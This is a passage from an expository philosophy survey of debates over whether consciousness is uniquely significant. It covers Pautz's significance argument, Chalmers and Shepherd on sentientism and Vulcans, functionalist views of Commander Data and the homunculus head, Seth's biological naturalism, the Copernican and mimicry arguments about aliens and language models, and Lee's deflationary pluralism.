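Dualism does not guarantee that consciousness is unique. Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, points out that philosophers usually count each exact value of mass as perfectly natural, though each is very similar to the next. An unfeeling robot might likewise have some other fundamental property that is not a kind of consciousness but closely resembles it. To rule this out, a dualist must add that nothing else could resemble consciousness so closely. Pautz believes we already know this from our own experience, and he uses it as a premise against reductive materialism.

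### Pautz's significance argument

When a woman looks at a tomato, she is conscious of a red colour and a round shape. Pautz's argument concerns this relation of being conscious of a quality. We can set it out in five steps:

1. Being conscious of a quality is utterly unlike any relation that a person has to a quality of which she is not conscious. It also gives her reasons for belief that those other relations do not.
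2. If reductive materialism is true, being conscious of a quality is a complex physical relation to it.
3. Any physical relation that could plausibly fill this place has close neighbours. Their definitions differ from its definition only in some small detail, and a person can have them to qualities of which she is not conscious.
4. Relations that are so nearly the same cannot differ so greatly in their nature or in the reasons they provide.
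5. Therefore, reductive materialism is false.

Pautz thinks the most promising physical relation is *tracking*. On this account, to be conscious of red is to be in an inner state that red normally causes and that is ready to produce beliefs about red. The account requires this readiness because a thermometer also has states that track the temperature, but it isn't conscious of anything. Materialists who accept this account usually identify colours with physical properties of surfaces, such as the proportions of light they reflect.

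#### The rock with a red core

Pautz describes a planet called Black-and-White Earth to show how close the neighbours can be. Every object there has a smaller object inside it. The outer objects are black, grey or white, and the inner ones are red, reddish-orange or green. An extremely fast chemical process links the two colours, so a red core always makes the surface around it black. Mary has lived on this planet all her life and has never seen inside anything. She now looks at a black rock with a red core.

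Both colours help to cause the state of Mary's brain. A tracking theorist will want to say that she is conscious only of the black, and Pautz allows that some definition of tracking gives this result. He calls the causal relation in that definition "cause-17". The number is arbitrary, but we can use it to define a neighbour:

- A colour *y* causes-18 a brain state *s* if and only if some property *z* causes-17 *s*, and *z* depends immediately on *y*.

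The black surface causes-17 Mary's brain state. The surface depends immediately on the red core, so the red causes-18 the same brain state. If we replace cause-17 with cause-18 throughout the definition of tracking-17, we get tracking-18. Mary tracks-17 the black and tracks-18 the red, and the two relations differ by one causal link.

Suppose that being conscious of a colour just is tracking-17 it. Then Mary's relation to the black, which is vividly present to her, is almost the same as her relation to the red, which she is not aware of. Pautz finds this as absurd as a man saying that his present state is almost exactly like his headache this morning, but that nobody should worry because it isn't an experience.

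He makes the result worse by putting a yellow core inside the red one. Mary tracks-19 the yellow, and of the three relations, only tracking-17 involves awareness. Yet on the reductive view, the difference between tracking-17 and tracking-18 is as small as the difference between tracking-18 and tracking-19.

#### Reasons for belief

The same case creates a dilemma for the reductionist about reasons for belief. If Mary sees black, grey and white objects side by side, her experience gives her a reason to believe that black is more like grey than like white. The reductionist must say whether tracking-18 gives similar reasons for beliefs about the hidden colours.

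If it does, Mary has a reason to believe that red is more like reddish-orange than like green, although she has never seen these colours or heard anything about them. When someone cracks the rocks open and shows her the colours, she gains no new reason to believe it.

If tracking-18 doesn't provide such reasons, a trivial difference between two relations determines whether a person has any reason at all. Pautz rejects this with a *small difference principle*. Roughly, if having one property necessarily gives someone a reason to believe or want something, then having a very similar property gives her a similar reason. Many small differences can still add up to a large one. In *The Epistemic Value of Conscious Acquaintance*, a talk based on the article, Pautz gives the example of a man who loses his hair one strand at a time. It would be bizarre if exactly 1,017 hairs gave him an overwhelming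 reason for despair and 1,016 gave him none.

Pautz also uses this dilemma to answer deflationary pluralism. He objects that Lee considers only pairs of beings, such as a human and an unconscious robot, and that pluralism looks much worse when both relations belong to one person. This is a good objection to the view that every relation very similar to consciousness must provide equal reasons. But Mary has only one brain state, with two causes, and it controls only one set of beliefs and actions. The burned alien has a state of its own that organises its whole life. A pluralist could perhaps deny that Mary has reasons concerning red and still hold that the alien's state is as significant as pain.

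#### Replies open to the reductionist

One possible reply is that "conscious of" doesn't definitely stand for one relation or the other. Mary would then definitely be conscious of either black or red, but it would be indefinite which. Pautz thinks this is plainly false, because there must be a fact about what her experience is like. He reports that the philosopher Cian Dorr, in conversation, was less troubled, because once we have described all the physical relations, we find nothing strange in them. Pautz also discusses David Papineau, who suggests that materialists must accept radical indeterminacy about some major questions about consciousness. Papineau regards this as an interesting consequence of materialism, not a refutation of it.

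The reductionist could also reply that "conscious of" definitely stands for tracking-17, although nothing about how people use the phrase explains why. Timothy Williamson similarly thinks that an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and that we can never find out what it is. This reply avoids the indeterminacy, but it requires a system of arbitrary facts about consciousness, thought and reference, and the reductionist still faces the dilemma about reasons.

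Reductionists can also reject tracking. Block and Papineau think that the qualities we experience are properties of our own brains, so the colour of a rock's core would be irrelevant. Pautz replies that someone who hallucinates something round is aware of roundness, although nothing in her brain need be round. He adds that his problem also arises for other reductionist theories. If consciousness were neurons firing in step 40 times a second, firing in step slightly more slowly would seem to be a very similar property.

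Whether such neighbours exist is partly an empirical question. Pautz concedes that consciousness could have turned out to be physical, complicated and still unlike anything else in nature. Some ancient thinkers believed that we see by rays that leave our eyes. If those rays had existed and nothing else had resembled them, a reductive theory of vision could have been consistent with the first premise. Pautz thinks we now know that the physical world doesn't contain anything so special. This seems likely for tracking, but it is less clear for the brain as a whole, since nobody knows which brain processes consciousness involves.

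A reductionist might instead deny that we know the first premise. Lee questions whether we can tell, just by having experiences, that nothing else is like them. Pautz replies that we know this in the same way we know that only another colour is very similar to a colour.

#### Irreducible but still physical

If the argument works, it rules out reductive materialism, but it doesn't establish dualism. Pautz describes a form of materialism on which facts about the brain fully determine facts about consciousness, although consciousness has no physical definition. He compares this to many philosophers' view that "reason" can't be defined in non-moral words, but two situations can't differ in their moral reasons unless they differ in some other way. On this form of materialism, an exact physical copy of a person would have to be conscious, even though consciousness is something over and above the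 arrangement of particles.

This form of materialism needs special laws that connect brain states with experiences, which makes it about as complicated as dualism. It may also bring back the problem of arbitrary lines. If, under these laws, only one of two nearly identical brain states produced experience, a tiny physical difference would again make an enormous difference. Pautz answers that there is probably a profound, undiscovered physical difference between brain states that produce consciousness and those that don't. If there isn't, his theory has a problem much like the one he finds in reductive materialism.

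### Sentientism and the moral status of zombies

Even if consciousness is unlike everything else in nature, it might not be the only thing that matters morally. A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions, as humans and dogs do but cups do not. *Sentientism* is the view that moral standing requires consciousness.

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, separates two forms of this view. *Broad sentientism*, which he now calls "consciousness sentientism", requires only the capacity for any kind of experience. *Affective sentientism* requires the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and suffering. Its best-known defenders are Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer. Chalmers leans towards the broad form but doesn't find it obvious. He thinks the affective form is almost obviously false.

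A zombie has no experience, so both forms of the view deny it moral standing. Chalmers tests this with a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or one or more zombies. He judges strongly that we should save the human rather than one zombie, and a little less strongly that we should save the human rather than five.

If we should save a human over a zombie, and nothing else distinguishes the two, then whatever the zombie has matters less than consciousness. That is enough to deny that zombies are quasi-conscious in the moral sense. Sentientism is a much stronger claim, because it implies that zombies don't matter for their own sake at all. Chalmers is unsure of this when he imagines having to kill either one conscious chicken or a whole planet of humanlike zombies. He would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance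 that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, eight billion zombies would have the expected importance of eight million chickens. He also thinks that intelligence, rationality and agency might give zombies some moral standing without consciousness.

### Vulcans

The two forms of sentientism disagree about *Vulcans*, beings who consciously perceive, think and act but never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers takes the name from *Star Trek*, but his Vulcans are more extreme than Mr Spock, who has some emotions. Vulcans may still want to advance science or help their families, because they judge these things to be important. No known human is like this. Even Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no anxiety or sadness, has plenty of pleasant experiences.

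On the affective view, Vulcans have no moral standing. Chalmers thinks that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and that we shouldn't kill five of them to save one ordinary human. He supports these judgements by considering humans whose feelings are extremely faint. If such people matter as much as anyone else, it's hard to believe that removing the last trace of feeling would leave them with no standing. If they matter only a little, then people with a narrow emotional range generally matter less than others, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

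The philosopher Declan Smithies defends the affective view by questioning whether Vulcans have good reasons to do anything. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds, though he doesn't want to hear anything and gets no pleasure from it. The disposition seems to give him no reason to turn them on. Chalmers replies that Vulcans are different because they act for ends they consider important. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other.

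Smithies has a better objection to the broad view. He imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. It is conscious, but it's hard to see how anything could be good or bad for it. Chalmers is unsure about the blob. He tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being partial moral standing, and that conscious thought gives it full standing. If so, a conscious being's moral standing depends on what kind of consciousness it has.

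Chalmers expects the choice between the two forms to matter little for how we treat animals, because nearly every conscious animal probably has feelings. It could matter more for AI systems, which might become conscious thinkers before they can feel pleasure or pain. Someone who accepted the affective view could build such systems and treat them as tools, which might be a moral catastrophe on the broad view.

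### Shepherd's challenge

Vulcans are a problem for broad sentientists too. Broad sentientists must explain why consciousness matters even when it never feels good or bad, with an explanation that doesn't also apply to zombies. Shepherd examines several attempts in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*.

Affective sentientists have an easier task, since the badness of pain seems to be part of how pain feels. David DeGrazia, who defends their view, imagines angels that are conscious and do what is right but have no feelings. He thinks nothing is at stake for them. Shepherd finds both this judgement and Chalmers's opposite judgement about Vulcans somewhat convincing.

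Shepherd is skeptical that the richness of Vulcans' experience makes them matter. He agrees with the philosopher Andrew Lee that a single experience of slight brightness has no value in itself, and he doubts that a large number of neutral experiences would be any better. Jonathan Birch suggests that Vulcans matter because they consciously register whether their interests succeed or fail. Shepherd replies that zombies can register this too, and that it's unclear why the registering has to be conscious.

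Shepherd thinks the best explanation appeals to *acquaintance*, a kind of direct contact with things that consciousness is supposed to give us. If some of those things are valuable, direct contact with them may be too. But a zombie could apparently know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and plan its life accordingly. Broad sentientists would have to show why knowing these things without acquaintance has no value. They could instead say that Vulcans matter because they have goals and projects, but zombies seem to have those too.

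One might object that a zombie misleads us when it asks for sympathy, because it talks about feelings it doesn't have. Shepherd therefore imagines a zombie version of a Vulcan, which never claims to feel anything and asks us only to respect its values and plans. He finds no good reason to sympathise with the conscious Vulcan but not with this one. Chalmers's explanation is that things can be genuinely meaningful, and so valuable, only to a conscious being. He calls this speculative, and someone who doubts sentientism may think it merely restates sentientism.

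Shepherd thinks a reasonable person could accept either form of sentientism, or the view that moral standing doesn't require consciousness. His challenge to sentientism is compatible with the claim that no zombie is quasi-conscious. He argues that zombies may deserve some moral consideration, but says this would leave open how much they deserve compared with conscious beings, so someone could accept his whole argument and still save one human over one zombie.

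### Which arguments need dualism

Only the argument that consciousness is as fundamental as mass or charge takes dualism as a premise. Strawson assumes materialism. Parfit's remark doesn't presuppose any theory of consciousness, although it is hard to combine with a reductive one. Pautz's conclusion is compatible with either dualism or non-reductive materialism. Chalmers's trolley cases don't need dualism because they work equally well with functional zombies, which a materialist can accept as possible.

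But a reductive materialist who shares Chalmers's judgements may be unable to defend them in the usual way, by saying that a zombie's "pain" is nothing like real pain. If consciousness is one complex physical property among many similar ones, an unfelt state might be very much like pain, and the small difference principle would then count against treating pain as terrible and the unfelt state as trivial. Pautz concludes that we should give up reductive materialism, whereas Lee assumes it and gives up the view that consciousness is uniquely significant.

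## The view that a functional duplicate would be conscious

Lee's challenge to common sense requires a being whose states work like ours but who feels nothing. Some philosophers think such a being is impossible. On their view, the burned alien is in pain because it has a state that does what pain does, so its case doesn't raise the question of whether an unfelt state could matter as much. They disagree about how much of our functional organisation the alien has to share.

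### Superficialism and psychofunctionalism

*Superficialism* is the view that having the folk profile is enough for consciousness. On this view, Commander Data is conscious because he has that profile, and so are both versions of the homunculus head. Block states the view more strongly, as the claim that consciousness *is* the organisation we share with Data. A newborn baby lacks the folk profile, so Block's claim implies that the baby isn't conscious, while the weaker claim allows that it could be conscious for some other reason.

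*Psychofunctionalism* is the view that consciousness is a functional role that scientific psychology will describe. On this view, Data isn't conscious, because he shares nothing with us beyond what the folk profile guarantees. The homunculus head is conscious if its little men carry out the steps of human psychology, but not if they only follow common-sense rules. Lee's empirical duplicate has our broad arrangement of perception, selection and short-term memory, so it is conscious if only that arrangement matters, but perhaps not if finer details matter too.

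Block objects that superficialism would leave some effects of pain unexplained. Suppose psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. If pain were just a disposition to moan, say "ouch" and so on, we might understand why people in pain moan, but not why a piano sounds sharp to them. The moaning is common knowledge and the effect on pitch is not, but that seems a poor reason for the two to need different kinds of explanation. A psychofunctionalist can add the effect on pitch to the functional role that defines pain. But each addition excludes beings who lack that effect, and a role that included every effect of human pain would exclude anyone with a different physiology.

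### Colours, computers and silicon neurons

If someone asks Data whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow, he gives the answer we would give. To do this, he needs inner states that relate to one another as our colour experiences do. Block rejects functionalism about experience, but he thinks a match this elaborate is a good reason to take Data's consciousness seriously.

A bolder argument relies on the principle that like effects have like causes. It holds that because our experiences help to cause our behaviour, and Data behaves as we do, experiences must cause his behaviour too. Block answers with two computers that perform the same computations, one electronic and one hydraulic. Fluid helps to produce the hydraulic computer's outputs, but it doesn't follow that the electronic one contains fluid. Nor does the electronic computer's lack of fluid show that the fluid in the hydraulic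 one has no effect.

The best-known argument for functionalism about experience is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Replacing one neuron surely wouldn't end the person's experience. If replacing all of them did, the experience would have to fade or vanish along the way while the person went on behaving as before. Supporters find this too strange to accept and conclude that the silicon brain is conscious. Even if they are right, the argument supports psychofunctionalism more than superficialism, because the surgeons preserve the brain's organisation down to the level of cells, which Data's chips do not.

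Block thinks the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on neurons, then replacing them changes the person's experience, and the person might not notice the change.

### Seth's biological case

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth doubts that silicon parts could do what neurons do. Neurons signal to one another partly through nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would need to detect it at an unmanageable number of points. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so their signalling is tied to their metabolism. There was no evolutionary pressure to separate what the brain does from what it is made of, whereas engineers deliberately separate a computer's software from its hardware.

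Seth defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He mainly argues against the claim that the right digital computation is enough for consciousness. One of his arguments is that the brain probably uses too little energy to work like a digital computer. A digital computer constantly corrects errors so that a program gives the same result on any machine, and this takes a lot of energy when programs are large. If the brain computes at all, its computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them. Seth says such arguments make the computational view less plausible but don't disprove it.

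These points seriously weaken the neuron-replacement argument. They weaken superficialism less, because the platitudes about pain don't involve nitric oxide and Data could satisfy them without any silicon neurons. The difficulty of copying a neuron doesn't show that Data feels nothing. To show that, Seth would need to establish that metabolism matters to experience itself, and not only to how human brains happen to work.

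In *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, their introduction to *Blockheads!*, Pautz and Stoljar report that Block also thinks something about our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character, is probably essential to experience. But Block says that we have no idea what evidence could settle whether Data is conscious. Pautz and Stoljar point out that these claims are in tension, because if the biological view is probably true, Data probably feels nothing.

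### The Copernican argument

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that nobody is likely to reproduce human cognition exactly in a very different material. But a being whose experience is unlike ours wouldn't have to reproduce human cognition, so they argue from aliens rather than from silicon copies of people.

Pober and Schwitzgebel's argument concerns *behaviourally sophisticated* species, defined only by their outward behaviour: they can pursue complex goals, communicate in complex ways and cooperate. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies. In one survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume only one per billion galaxies, which still gives a thousand.

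These species probably differ a good deal in their chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of other sets that would work about as well by certain measures. In clouds of sulphuric acid, like those on Venus, living things might use silicon widely.

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we should presume behaviourally sophisticated aliens to be conscious. They extend to consciousness the *Copernican principle* in astronomy, which is the assumption, without evidence to the contrary, that the Earth has no special position in the universe. If only humans, or humans and a few other species, were conscious, we would be astonishingly lucky, because all the other species that build spaceships, recite poetry and announce their discoveries would do so without feeling anything.

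One objection is that perhaps a tenth of these species are conscious, so we would be only a little lucky to be among them. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that the difference between the conscious species and the rest shouldn't be arbitrary. If we met aliens who seemed unable to learn or to represent themselves, we would have a specific reason to doubt that they were conscious, but merely discovering that their brains run on hydraulics would not give us one.

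Another objection is that only conscious beings can wonder about their luck, so we shouldn't be surprised to find that we are conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer by imagining an alien who surveys all these species, including ours. Without evidence specific to humans, the alien would have no grounds for singling us out as conscious.

The argument gives a good reason to presume that such aliens are conscious, but it doesn't establish any form of functionalism. Schwitzgebel and Pober treat behaviour as evidence of consciousness and stay neutral about what consciousness is. Even Seth could hold that all of the aliens are conscious and Data is not, since the aliens evolved and are alive, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

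The argument also doesn't refute Lee. It assumes that consciousness is so special that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only we had it. But this would not be a remarkable coincidence if every species had its own equally significant property. In a note that cites Lee, Schwitzgebel and Pober consider the possibility that aliens in one galaxy have "schmonsciousness" and those in another have "bronsciousness", different properties that give their lives just as much meaning and value. They say that they could restate their principle to cover consciousness and all these other properties, or whatever they have in common. The restated principle, however, no longer implies that the aliens are conscious.

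### Why the presumption doesn't cover mimics

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend the presumption to machines that people build to resemble us. One of their examples is butterfly mimicry. Monarchs are toxic, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroys evolved a similar pattern because it deters the same predators. A monarch's wings are good evidence that it is toxic. A viceroy might be toxic too, but its wings aren't good evidence of that, because the way predators react to monarchs is enough to explain the pattern.

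In the same way, a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on doesn't intend to greet anyone. Its designers chose the sound because people say it when they greet each other and children recognise it. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that simple language models have the same structure. If a model writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, we can explain the sentence by the human writing the model is based on and the readers its developers built it for. The same sentence from a person would be evidence of knowledge, and so of a conscious mind, but it isn't when it comes from the model, at least without further argument.

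A robot and an alien could behave equally well and still not deserve the same presumption of consciousness. In *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, an interview in Nautilus, Schwitzgebel says that anyone who treats sophisticated AI systems differently from aliens needs a reason, and that mimicry is one for current language models. This reason is weaker for systems that are also trained to reach goals or get answers right, because such training can produce abilities that don't depend on seeming human. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that their argument is harder to apply in these cases.

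A superficialist can accept all of this. The mimicry argument blocks the inference from outward signs to consciousness, and Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that if an alien and a robot share whatever structure matters for consciousness, both are conscious or neither is. If Data's designer wanted to fool people, Data's screams alone are poor evidence of pain. But Block stipulates that Data also has inner states with the right causes and effects, and the superficialist thinks these are enough to make Data conscious.

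### Doubts about the homunculus head

Many people doubt that the homunculus head could feel anything. If they are right, the common-sense version refutes superficialism and the psychological version refutes psychofunctionalism. McLaughlin relies on the case in his chapter in *Blockheads!*.

Phillips doubts that the intuition is good enough evidence for this conclusion. People are quick to see a mind in anything with a face, but they are also prone to deny full minds to people they regard as outsiders. The head may seem mindless only because it is so strange. Phillips is especially critical of Tye, who thinks that "patently" nobody would do wrong by dismantling the system after an hour, and who gives little argument for this. Block was more careful, writing in 1978 that such intuitions are fallible and that the doubts about the head would soon disappear given a well-supported theory.

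The mimicry argument points to another possible explanation of the intuition. We may distrust the head's winces, as we distrust the toy's "hello", because someone built the head to imitate a human. We could test this by imagining a body that evolved with a colony of tiny creatures in its head and was never modelled on anyone. It's much less obvious that such a being would feel nothing.

In a companion case, Block imagines that tiny aliens build spacecraft that behave exactly like elementary particles, and that your body gradually comes to be made of them. He thinks you would stay conscious because your physiology wouldn't change. If so, the presence of many little creatures in a system doesn't rule out experience, and Block can say that the head lacks experience because it lacks neurons. But Phillips asks why biology should be the level that matters. Block argued that nothing in current psychology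 explains experience, and one could say the same of current physiology. Other things being equal, Phillips thinks we should prefer the most general theory that fits the evidence, which favours psychofunctionalism.

### Experience without the usual role

McLaughlin's other argument against superficialism is that some people have experience without the folk profile, such as patients who wake under anaesthesia and feel pain but cannot move. This would be impossible if consciousness were the folk profile.

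The standard reply is Shoemaker's test of *paradigmatic embodiment*, which judges a brain by what it would do in an ordinary adult body. The paralysed patients pass this test. Phillips also distrusts intuitions about the cases in which even the inner effects of pain are missing, so he finds McLaughlin's argument against superficialism inconclusive.

The reply works for paralysed adults but not for newborns. A newborn's brain would not produce an adult's beliefs, plans and requests for help even in an adult's body, because it isn't organised to produce them. Anyone who identifies consciousness with the folk profile must either deny that newborns are conscious or choose a less demanding profile.

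McLaughlin also offers an explanation of why we are so confident that babies are conscious. Block reports his view that other people's behaviour is evidence of their consciousness because it is evidence that they are physically like us. We are sure that a paralysed patient with Alzheimer's disease has sensations, although the patient functions very differently from us, because we know that the patient has a human brain. Once we find out what Data is made of, his behaviour is no longer evidence that he is physically like us. Block replies that none of this shows that superficialism is false, because if it is true, Data already shares with us the property that matters. This seems right, but the superficialist then lacks the usual evidence for other minds and needs some other reason to believe that Data is conscious.

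### What a newborn shares with Commander Data

Lee turns the contrast between babies and androids into an objection to superficialism:

1. A newborn and Data are both quasi-conscious.
2. According to the superficialist, every quasi-conscious being is conscious, so both are conscious.
3. Consciousness is one natural property, not a list of alternatives.
4. So the newborn and Data share a natural property that is enough for consciousness.
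5. But they may have nothing relevant in common except a very abstract organisation, which a bumblebee or a smartphone might have too.

The superficialist would then have to say that the bee or the phone is conscious. Lee finds this implausible for the bee. He adds that if it were true, consciousness would be so abstract that we would have a separate reason to doubt its significance. He prefers to say that either the baby or Data isn't conscious, but that each has a state as significant as consciousness.

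The objection doesn't really depend on Lee's notion of quasi-consciousness. Superficialists already believe that Data is conscious, and almost everyone believes that babies are, so superficialists need to explain what Data and babies have in common.

The weak point is the fifth step, which Lee puts forward only as a possibility. Block cites the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin's observation that a vast number of properties follow from the folk profile, and that any of them could be what consciousness is. Block can rule out some, such as having complex inputs and outputs, because mindless computers share these, but he admits that others may be harder to dismiss. A baby, for example, cries when hurt, learns, and has preferences. Data does all this too, and a phone doesn't. A bumblebee might, but a theory that implies bees are conscious is much easier to believe than one that implies phones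 are.

Superficialists could also borrow an idea from Lewis. As Pautz and Stoljar describe his theory, what an experience is like depends on the role that the person's inner state plays in normal members of our species. A baby's brain state could then be pain because such states play the role of pain in adults, and Data's state could be pain because it plays that role in him. Neither is true of a phone's states. But this implies that whether a baby is in pain depends partly on what goes on in other people, which is hard to believe. Lee's objection therefore seriously challenges superficialism but does not refute it.

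### Could consciousness be disjunctive?

Someone who thinks that both Data and the baby are conscious could instead reject the third step. A *disjunctive* property is one that things can have in two or more unrelated ways, as a stone can be jade by being either of two minerals. Block takes seriously the possibility that consciousness is disjunctive, in which case being conscious would mean having either our electrochemical mechanism or Data's electronic one. He sees no contradiction in a property being a single kind mentally but a mixture physically. Money is similar, since coins and bank records have little in common physically.

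But Block thinks we could never have a good reason to believe that consciousness is disjunctive. We accept that water is H₂O because this explains why ice floats, among other things. Disjunctive identities rarely explain anything. Water usually freezes by forming a lattice of molecules, while molten glass hardens without one. We can explain more by treating freezing and hardening as two processes than by defining freezing as the formation of either a lattice or a hard, disordered mass. The same reasoning would lead us to treat our mechanism and Data's as different.

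Lee rejects the disjunctive view for two reasons. First, he thinks it comes uncomfortably close to denying that consciousness exists. When we learn that "jade" covers two unrelated minerals, it is more or less a matter of words whether we say that jade is a mixed category or that jade doesn't exist and only the two minerals do. Second, he assumes that our words stand for unified natural kinds unless our use of them strongly suggests otherwise, and nothing in our use of "conscious" suggests that it stands for a mixed category that includes Data.

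Block might not accept that assumption, since he thinks the disjunctive view could be true even if we could never know it. But the view wouldn't help anyone who wants consciousness to mark the deepest division in nature, because it allows Data to be conscious by making consciousness a category like jade, which marks a shallow division.

### If superficialism is true

If the baby, Data and the burned alien are all conscious because they share some very abstract organisation, then deflationary pluralism, as Lee defines it, is false. Lee thinks a similar view still holds, because an impartial observer would probably not consider this shared organisation much more significant than the differences between our mechanisms and the alien's.

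This helps Lee only with descriptive significance. If superficialism is true, the alien's burned limb really hurts, and anyone who thinks pain is bad has the usual reason to give the alien an anaesthetic.

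## The view that an unconscious being could have something equally significant

Suppose that superficialism is false and the burned alien feels nothing. Deflationary pluralists think its state could still matter about as much as pain, though most people would conclude that it matters far less. On the pluralists' view, consciousness is only one of a family of consciousness-like properties, several of which are about equally significant, and the alien may have one of the others.

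### A conditional claim

Lee argues only that deflationary pluralism is plausible if reductive materialism is true. He understands reductive materialism broadly. He thinks its most plausible version probably defines consciousness in functional terms, but he also allows infinitely long definitions, such as an endless list of alternatives. He doubts that consciousness has a definition of that length.

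The condition excludes other views besides dualism. Panpsychists, who think some form of consciousness is present throughout nature, usually treat consciousness as a basic ingredient of the world. So do many Russellian monists, who think physics describes only what matter does and that experience belongs to what matter is in itself. The condition also excludes the non-reductive form of materialism that Pautz describes. On all these views, there is an obvious reason to think consciousness is special, and Lee's argument does not apply.

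The argument depends much less on whether consciousness is hard to explain. Many philosophers believe in an *explanatory gap*: even complete knowledge of the brain would leave it puzzling why there is any experience. Someone could accept the gap and still think that consciousness is nothing special in the universe and is interesting only because it puzzles us, while a philosopher who denies the gap, on the grounds that common-sense platitudes define consciousness, could still agree with Strawson that no line in reality is more important. Lee generally assumes that the gap exists but says that little in the argument depends on it.

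### What deflationary pluralists accept

In his review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Phillips describes Lee's chapter as exploring the significance of consciousness "(or lack thereof)". In the 2012 draft, at least, Lee challenges only the belief that nothing else of its kind is as significant as consciousness. He doesn't argue that consciousness itself lacks significance. He also distinguishes his view from each of several more drastic ones that likewise imply there is no deep division between conscious beings and the rest.

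An *error theorist* about consciousness says that there are no conscious beings, and so no division between conscious and unconscious ones. Illusionists hold a view of this sort. Lee treats the existence of experience as a *Moorean fact*, something we are more certain of than we could be of any philosophical argument against it.

An *expressivist* says that sentences about experience express attitudes rather than state facts. On this view, "That lobster is in pain" works much like "Leave it alone!" Lee finds this implausible. Although we attach great moral importance to consciousness, calling someone conscious is not the same as evaluating them, since a torturer can agree with his victim that she is in pain.

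A *nihilist* about some kind of significance says that nothing has it. For example, a nihilist about descriptive significance would say that two electrons are objectively no more alike than an electron and a banana. On this view, nothing would mark a deep division in nature, including consciousness. Lee does not find this view credible.

Other philosophers might say that some properties are significant but consciousness isn't one of them. Consciousness could be a mixed category like jade, so that even one person's headaches and visual experiences have nothing deep in common. It could also be *epiphenomenal*, meaning that brain activity produces it but it has no effects of its own. Or experience might do much less to justify our beliefs than we suppose.

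A deflationary pluralist can reject all these views. She can say that consciousness exists, that claims about it are true or false, that some properties are more significant than others, and that consciousness is among the significant ones. Lee illustrates the point with a remark by Fred Dretske, who thought consciousness obviously matters to behaviour, since without it we would be blind and keep bumping into things. Lee is willing to grant this, but it leaves open whether an unconscious creature could have some other state that stops it from bumping into things.

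### People who leave out lobsters

Lee describes three kinds of property that might be as significant as consciousness. The least controversial kind differs from consciousness only slightly in where its boundary falls.

Suppose that lobsters are just barely conscious. Lee imagines a group, the lobster exclusionists, who have a word they use almost exactly as we use "conscious", except that the boundary of their concept falls in a slightly different place and leaves lobsters out. We and the exclusionists agree that if lobsters consciously feel pain, it is wrong to boil them alive. But the exclusionists mean something different by "consciously", so we conclude that boiling lobsters is wrong, while they may conclude that it's fine.

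According to common sense, the exclusionists are making a mistake, because their concept prevents them from noticing the similarity between lobsters and humans that matters. A pluralist about small shifts of boundary thinks instead that the exclusionists' word picks out a property just as significant as consciousness, so their way of dividing up the world is as reasonable as ours. To say this about boiling lobsters, she has to be a pluralist about moral significance. If she is a pluralist only about descriptive significance, she is committed only to the claim that the exclusionists' word marks as deep a division in nature as ours does.

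Lee expects most materialists to accept pluralism about such small shifts once they think about it, because it is hard to see how a property could differ so little from consciousness yet matter so much less. Pautz starts from much the same thought and concludes that reductive materialism is false.

The lobster case shows how something else could be as significant as consciousness, but it doesn't provide an example of an unconscious being that is quasi-conscious, because everything the exclusionists' concept covers is also covered by ours. For such an example, we would need people whose concept is slightly broader than ours and includes, say, a species of shrimp that just fails to be conscious.

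### Other levels of description

Humans already have another kind of rival property. We can describe the party guest who holds a phone number in mind by saying that some mechanism in her selects information and stores it briefly. We can add how much the store holds, how quickly its contents fade and how she refreshes them by silent repetition, and continue until we are describing individual neurons. All these descriptions are true of her at once, and each ascribes a different property to her.

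If consciousness is a functional property, it presumably belongs to one of these levels. A pluralist about levels says that some more abstract properties, and some more detailed ones, matter about as much as consciousness does.

Only properties more abstract than consciousness could make an unconscious being quasi-conscious, because a being that matched us in more detail than consciousness requires would be conscious. Commander Data, for example, has our folk profile but isn't conscious if psychofunctionalism is true. A pluralist may think that this more abstract property is just as significant as consciousness.

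The homunculus head seems an awkward case for this pluralist, because it also has the folk profile, yet many people can't believe that it has anything as significant as consciousness. Lee notes that a pluralist who shares this reaction can restrict the folk profile to exclude such cases, much as Block does when he stipulates how Data is built.

### Aliens without synchronised firing

The boldest kind of pluralism is about properties that no human has. Suppose again that human consciousness is the synchronised neural firing that combines information in our brains. Lee imagines aliens that have nothing like neurons and combine information through some other property.

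On this supposition, the aliens aren't conscious if superficialism is false. Common sense then sees a deep difference between them and us. Since they have no inner life, they seem to know the world only in an impoverished way and to lack the moral status of human beings. A pluralist about alien realisations replies that whatever combines information in the aliens may be as interesting a property as synchronised firing, and may mark just as deep a division in nature. She may also claim that it matters as much to knowledge or to moral standing, but those are additional claims.

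A pluralist about levels compares properties that humans have, whereas a pluralist about alien realisations compares a property we have with one we lack. Someone could accept either view without the other. Lee focuses on these two views because they seem to conflict with common sense much more than reductive materialism alone does.

### Standing out locally and globally

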